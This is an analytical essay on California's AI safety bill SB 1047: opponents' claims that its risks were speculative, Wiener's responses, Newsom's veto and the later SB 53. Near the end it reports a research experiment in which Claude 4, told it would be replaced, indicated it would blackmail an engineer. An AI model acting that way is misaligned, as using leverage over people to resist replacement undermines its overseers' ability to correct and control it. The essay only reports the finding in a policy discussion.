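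These changes did little to make the decision to release an open model easier. The bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, including through its derivatives. Developers also had to test for the effects of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The developer of a closed model could watch for misuse and fix a weak safeguard after release, but the publisher of an open model would have had to judge in advance what the model could do once a user removed its safeguards.

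The bill's reasonable care rule was stricter for open models, but only once they became capable enough to be dangerous. The R Street coalition predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". That would have happened if tests kept finding serious risks, or if companies refused to publish models without being nearly certain they were safe. The rule would still have allowed companies to release models when tests found little danger.

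### Stoica's prediction about Chinese models

Ion Stoica, who testified against the bill in July, predicted that if it passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year, according to The Markup. Three of the six top-ranked open models on Chatbot Arena, an evaluation method Stoica had helped create, already came from China.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so it cannot have caused the lead that Chinese developers later took in open models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and in late 2026 the best open models are Chinese, though they remain some months behind the best closed ones. Stoica may still have been right that the bill would have made the American position worse, but the Chinese lead is not evidence for that.

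DeepSeek's success gives some reason to doubt that the bill's duties would have been decisive. The company estimated that it spent about $5.6 million on computing to train V3, the base for its R1 model. An American company could have trained and published a model at that cost without any duties under the bill's final text. The bill would have mattered more for open models that cost over $100 million to train.

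### Whether companies would have left California

Chamber of Progress warned on its campaign page that technology companies would "flee the state", taking their tax revenue with them. The R Street coalition added that California depends heavily on taxes on investment gains, so losing even a few startups could hurt its budget. At the June hearing, Daylami worried that companies would develop AI in neighboring states instead.

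Wiener called the argument that developers would leave California "a little bit of a red herring". In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) explained that the duties applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was located. A company that moved its headquarters would still be covered unless it also gave up its customers in California, which Wiener described as the world's fifth-largest economy.

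Wiener compared the bill to California's privacy law, which says explicitly that it covers companies doing business in the state. But SB 1047 defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model, and did not mention doing business in California. Ramaswamy noted that courts presume state laws apply only within the state, and concluded that companies could avoid the bill by moving out of California.

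Wiener was probably right about companies that sold their models to Californians, because the sale would have taken place partly in the state. Ramaswamy's point is stronger for the duties that applied before training, since a court might have hesitated to apply them to work done in Texas. The law would have been even harder to enforce against a foreign publisher of open models with no staff or customers in California.

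Neither Ramaswamy nor Wiener had good evidence about what companies would do. Ramaswamy cited Tesla's move to Texas and a new Apple campus in North Carolina, but did not show that technology regulation had caused either. Wiener recalled that opponents of the state's 2018 privacy law had also predicted an exodus, which did not happen. The privacy law is a closer comparison, although it did not regulate how companies develop AI models.

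Ramaswamy's better example was Europe. In the summer of 2024, Apple and Meta announced that they would withhold some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. The European market is larger than California's, so Wiener could not safely assume that every developer would keep selling in California. A company could have stayed in San Francisco and still refused to offer its newest model to Californian customers, including startups that wanted to build on it.

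## Whether the risks were speculative, and how the veto answered

The possible harm to startups and open models would have been easier to accept if SB 1047 had prevented real disasters, but Chamber of Progress argued that the disasters were imaginary. In the group's March letter, O'Boyle wrote that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" about runaway machines and other nightmares with "no basis in reality".

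The coalition that asked for a veto in August worded its objection more carefully. In a letter published by R Street Institute, it called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet caused mass casualties by misusing a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model), but it called the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real".

O'Boyle returned to stronger language after the Assembly passed the bill. ABC News quoted the group's complaint about "science fiction fantasies" and O'Boyle's statement likening the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. There is no record of Singleton using any of these phrases.

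### Impossible, unproven or hard to measure

O'Boyle and the coalition treated two different claims as one. "No basis in reality" implies that AI could not cause such harm, while "theoretical" may mean only that it has not done so yet. Other opponents, including Ion Stoica, argued more modestly that the danger might be real, but that researchers could not yet measure it well enough for lawmakers to regulate it.

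The coalition's only evidence that AI could not cause a catastrophe was a quotation about academic research, according to which language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and so pose no existential threat. Even if that is right, it does not address the risks the bill covered, because an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that already has the relevant skill, and the harms in SB 1047 fell far short of human extinction.

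The coalition's claim that no such disaster had happened was better supported, but it was little evidence about the models the bill covered. A critical harm had to involve a covered model or a derivative of one. Neither existed by August 2024, so no critical harm could have occurred, however dangerous the next generation might turn out to be.

The economic damage was also a forecast, since the bill had not taken effect. The coalition expected compliance costs and uncertainty about which models the law would cover. It pointed out that the cost threshold relied on average cloud prices, although large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. That was a drafting problem, but it mattered only for models that cost close to $100 million to train. In his March letter, O'Boyle also made predictions about benefits, suggesting that AI could bring advances against Alzheimer's disease and that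 the bill threatened them.

At the June hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said nobody had told her directly that they disputed the definition of critical harm. She took this as a sign of agreement that the state should prevent such events. But opponents could agree that a biological attack would be terrible and still doubt that AI would make one more likely.

### The case for acting early

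The bill's supporters acknowledged that existing models did not pose these dangers. According to CalMatters, Ari Kagan told the June hearing that the bill addressed threats such as the loss of California's electric grid or another pandemic, "risks that current models do not pose but the next generation may". Wiener said the models he had in mind did not exist yet, as far as anyone knew.

In his August letter to Representative Lofgren, Wiener wrote that the bill was concerned with new pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks, not "Terminator" scenarios. He quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and thought such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year. He also cited the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Wiener added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological and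 nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models.

This evidence is enough to reject the phrase "no basis in reality", but it consists mostly of forecasts and warnings. It does not measure how much a model would help an attacker, or establish how likely a catastrophe was or how soon one might come.

Wiener made a weaker argument in the last week of the session, when he said that critics who thought the risks were fake should have no problem with the bill. A developer whose model proved harmless would still have paid for tests, audits and legal advice, though it would have had much less to fear from the liability provisions, which were among the opponents' main complaints.

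Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked Wiener in June what harm there was in waiting. He answered that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media and acted only after the damage was done. At the July hearing, Dan Hendrycks made the same point about social media, according to CalMatters.

Stoica wanted his proposed research on benchmarks to come first. Lawmakers could then require testing if companies still refused to do it. He compared AI to the car industry, which nobody regulated in 1900. Wiener replied that by the time regulation came, in the 1960s, a "massive number of people had died".

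The history of cars supports each man's argument less than he suggested. Cars killed people in many separate crashes, so engineers had decades of data on what made a car safe. An engineered pathogen could kill as many people in one event, before anyone had learned from smaller accidents. That is a good reason to act before the first disaster. It also means lawmakers acting early would have had little evidence about which precautions worked.

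Some of the benchmarks Stoica asked for already existed. Hendrycks told the committee about one he had created with the company Scale AI, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test is indirect, as its name suggests, because a model's answers do not show whether a person could build a weapon with its help. SB 1047 would have produced more such evidence by making developers test their models, but it would also have exposed them to lawsuits over tests that Stoica considered unready.

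O'Boyle and the coalition preferred to punish people who misuse AI and leave developers alone. Wiener answered, according to Transformer, that for some risks it is too late to send someone to jail afterwards. He was right about mass-casualty attacks, since some attackers do not fear prison and a sentence cannot undo the deaths. Punishing the user makes more sense for crimes such as ordinary fraud, which SB 1047 did not address.

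### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, but rejected the claim that the risks were imaginary. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

| Question | Chamber of Progress and its coalition | Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a danger to address? | The harms are theoretical | Disagrees with those who see no problem to solve |
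| Should the state act before a catastrophe? | It should hold people who misuse AI responsible | Yes, with safeguards and enforceable penalties |
| What should the rules depend on? | Specific harms and uses | Actual risks, including where and how a system is used |
| Does the bill target the right models? | It favors the largest existing models, and its thresholds are unclear | It misses smaller models that may be as dangerous |
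| Would it affect innovation? | It would set back AI badly | It could curtail innovation |

Newsom came closest to the group's view when he objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating AI by how it is used works better against discrimination in hiring or lending than against the harms in SB 1047. An attacker could get help with a weapon from a general chatbot that no bank or hospital uses. The bill regulated whole models because the same model can do both harmless and dangerous things.

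His point about smaller models was stronger. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's later bill, describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. SB 1047 would not have covered such a specialized system. But this is an argument for regulating some smaller models as well, which Chamber of Progress did not want.

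Newsom also asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis", in effect a study of how AI capabilities were developing. He pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. His request resembled Stoica's call for research first, although Newsom did not say how much evidence would be enough.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those criticisms are compatible, because a law can burden harmless large models while missing dangerous small ones. Wiener's better complaint was that the governor's office had not offered this input while there was still time to amend the bill.

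Much of the group's case does not appear in the veto message. Newsom did not mention perjury, open models, startups or companies leaving the state.

No available evidence shows that Chamber of Progress, let alone Singleton's two sentences, caused the veto. The group did campaign for it. It released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). But Google, Meta, OpenAI and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, while more than 125 people from the entertainment industry urged Newsom to sign it.

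Newsom told the newspaper that with a bill like this, the outcome depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are. The remark suggests that lobbying mattered but does not show whose. In KQED's *California Blinks*, Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, guessed that a veto had seemed safer because so many in the industry had warned of harm and few people in Sacramento could judge the warnings.

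### The expert group and SB 53

Along with the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li and other researchers would help the state develop evidence-based safeguards, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* reported. Li, who had criticized SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published their final report in June 2025.

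According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the experts advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond earlier technology such as search engines. This standard lets researchers test the complaint that the risks were speculative. The committee's staff cited an MIT exercise in which students using chatbots took less than an hour to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and obtain instructions for making them. Staff did not report how students with only a search engine would have done, so their account does not establish the marginal risk.

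Rather than wait for answers to such questions, the experts wanted companies to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and they wanted a system for reporting incidents. They drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. AI companies know the most about their own models, so disclosure would help fill the gap in evidence that Stoica and Newsom had complained about.

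Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53, a narrower bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It applies to developers that train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

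These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish only basic information about each model. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

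SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident causing death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers that break the rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far below the maximum under SB 1047. The law does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, or ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk.

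*California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53 and called for another veto. An analyst writing for the group argued that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and lacked clear standards, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*.

The complaint about paperwork is accurate, since the state can fine a company for failing to publish a document even if nobody is hurt. But it fits poorly with the group's opposition a year earlier to the final text of SB 1047, which largely tied civil penalties to actual harm. Fines imposed only after a disaster would also do little to make companies reveal risks beforehand.

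The objection about unclear standards carried over more easily to SB 53. Committee staff acknowledged that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. But the consequences are milder. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's precautions inadequate, whereas under SB 53 a developer writes its own framework and has to keep to it. This reduces companies' uncertainty but also gives them a reason to promise little.

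The group's other main objections to SB 1047 mostly did not apply to SB 53. The bill does not require anyone to certify that a model is safe, it does not hold developers responsible for what other people do with their models, and its revenue threshold exempts startups from most of its requirements.

Three other trade associations now criticized SB 53 for covering too few companies. In a joint letter that the committee quoted, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association wrote that the bill ignored the "very real risks" of dangerous models from small developers. They cited DeepSeek and the expert group, which had warned against thresholds based on a company's size. They may have raised the point for tactical reasons, but it contradicts the view that catastrophic risk is science fiction.

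### Evidence since the veto

By September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had reported in its analysis of SB 53 that some frontier models had become better at carrying out cyberattacks, which fits Wiener's warnings. The analysis also described an experiment in which researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer.

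Committee staff noted that such behavior had appeared in research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the danger. They quoted the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and nearly 100 other experts had prepared, on the dilemma lawmakers faced. Early precautions based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

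In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software. A company can benefit from advertising how powerful its product is, so the restriction alone is limited evidence of danger.

None of this is a critical harm under SB 1047, which defined the term as requiring mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The experiments and Anthropic's decision concerned what models might do.

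This evidence is therefore consistent with the coalition's narrower claim that nobody has yet used AI to cause such a catastrophe. But the lack of a catastrophe does not show that precautions were unnecessary, since Anthropic took its own when it held back Mythos Preview.
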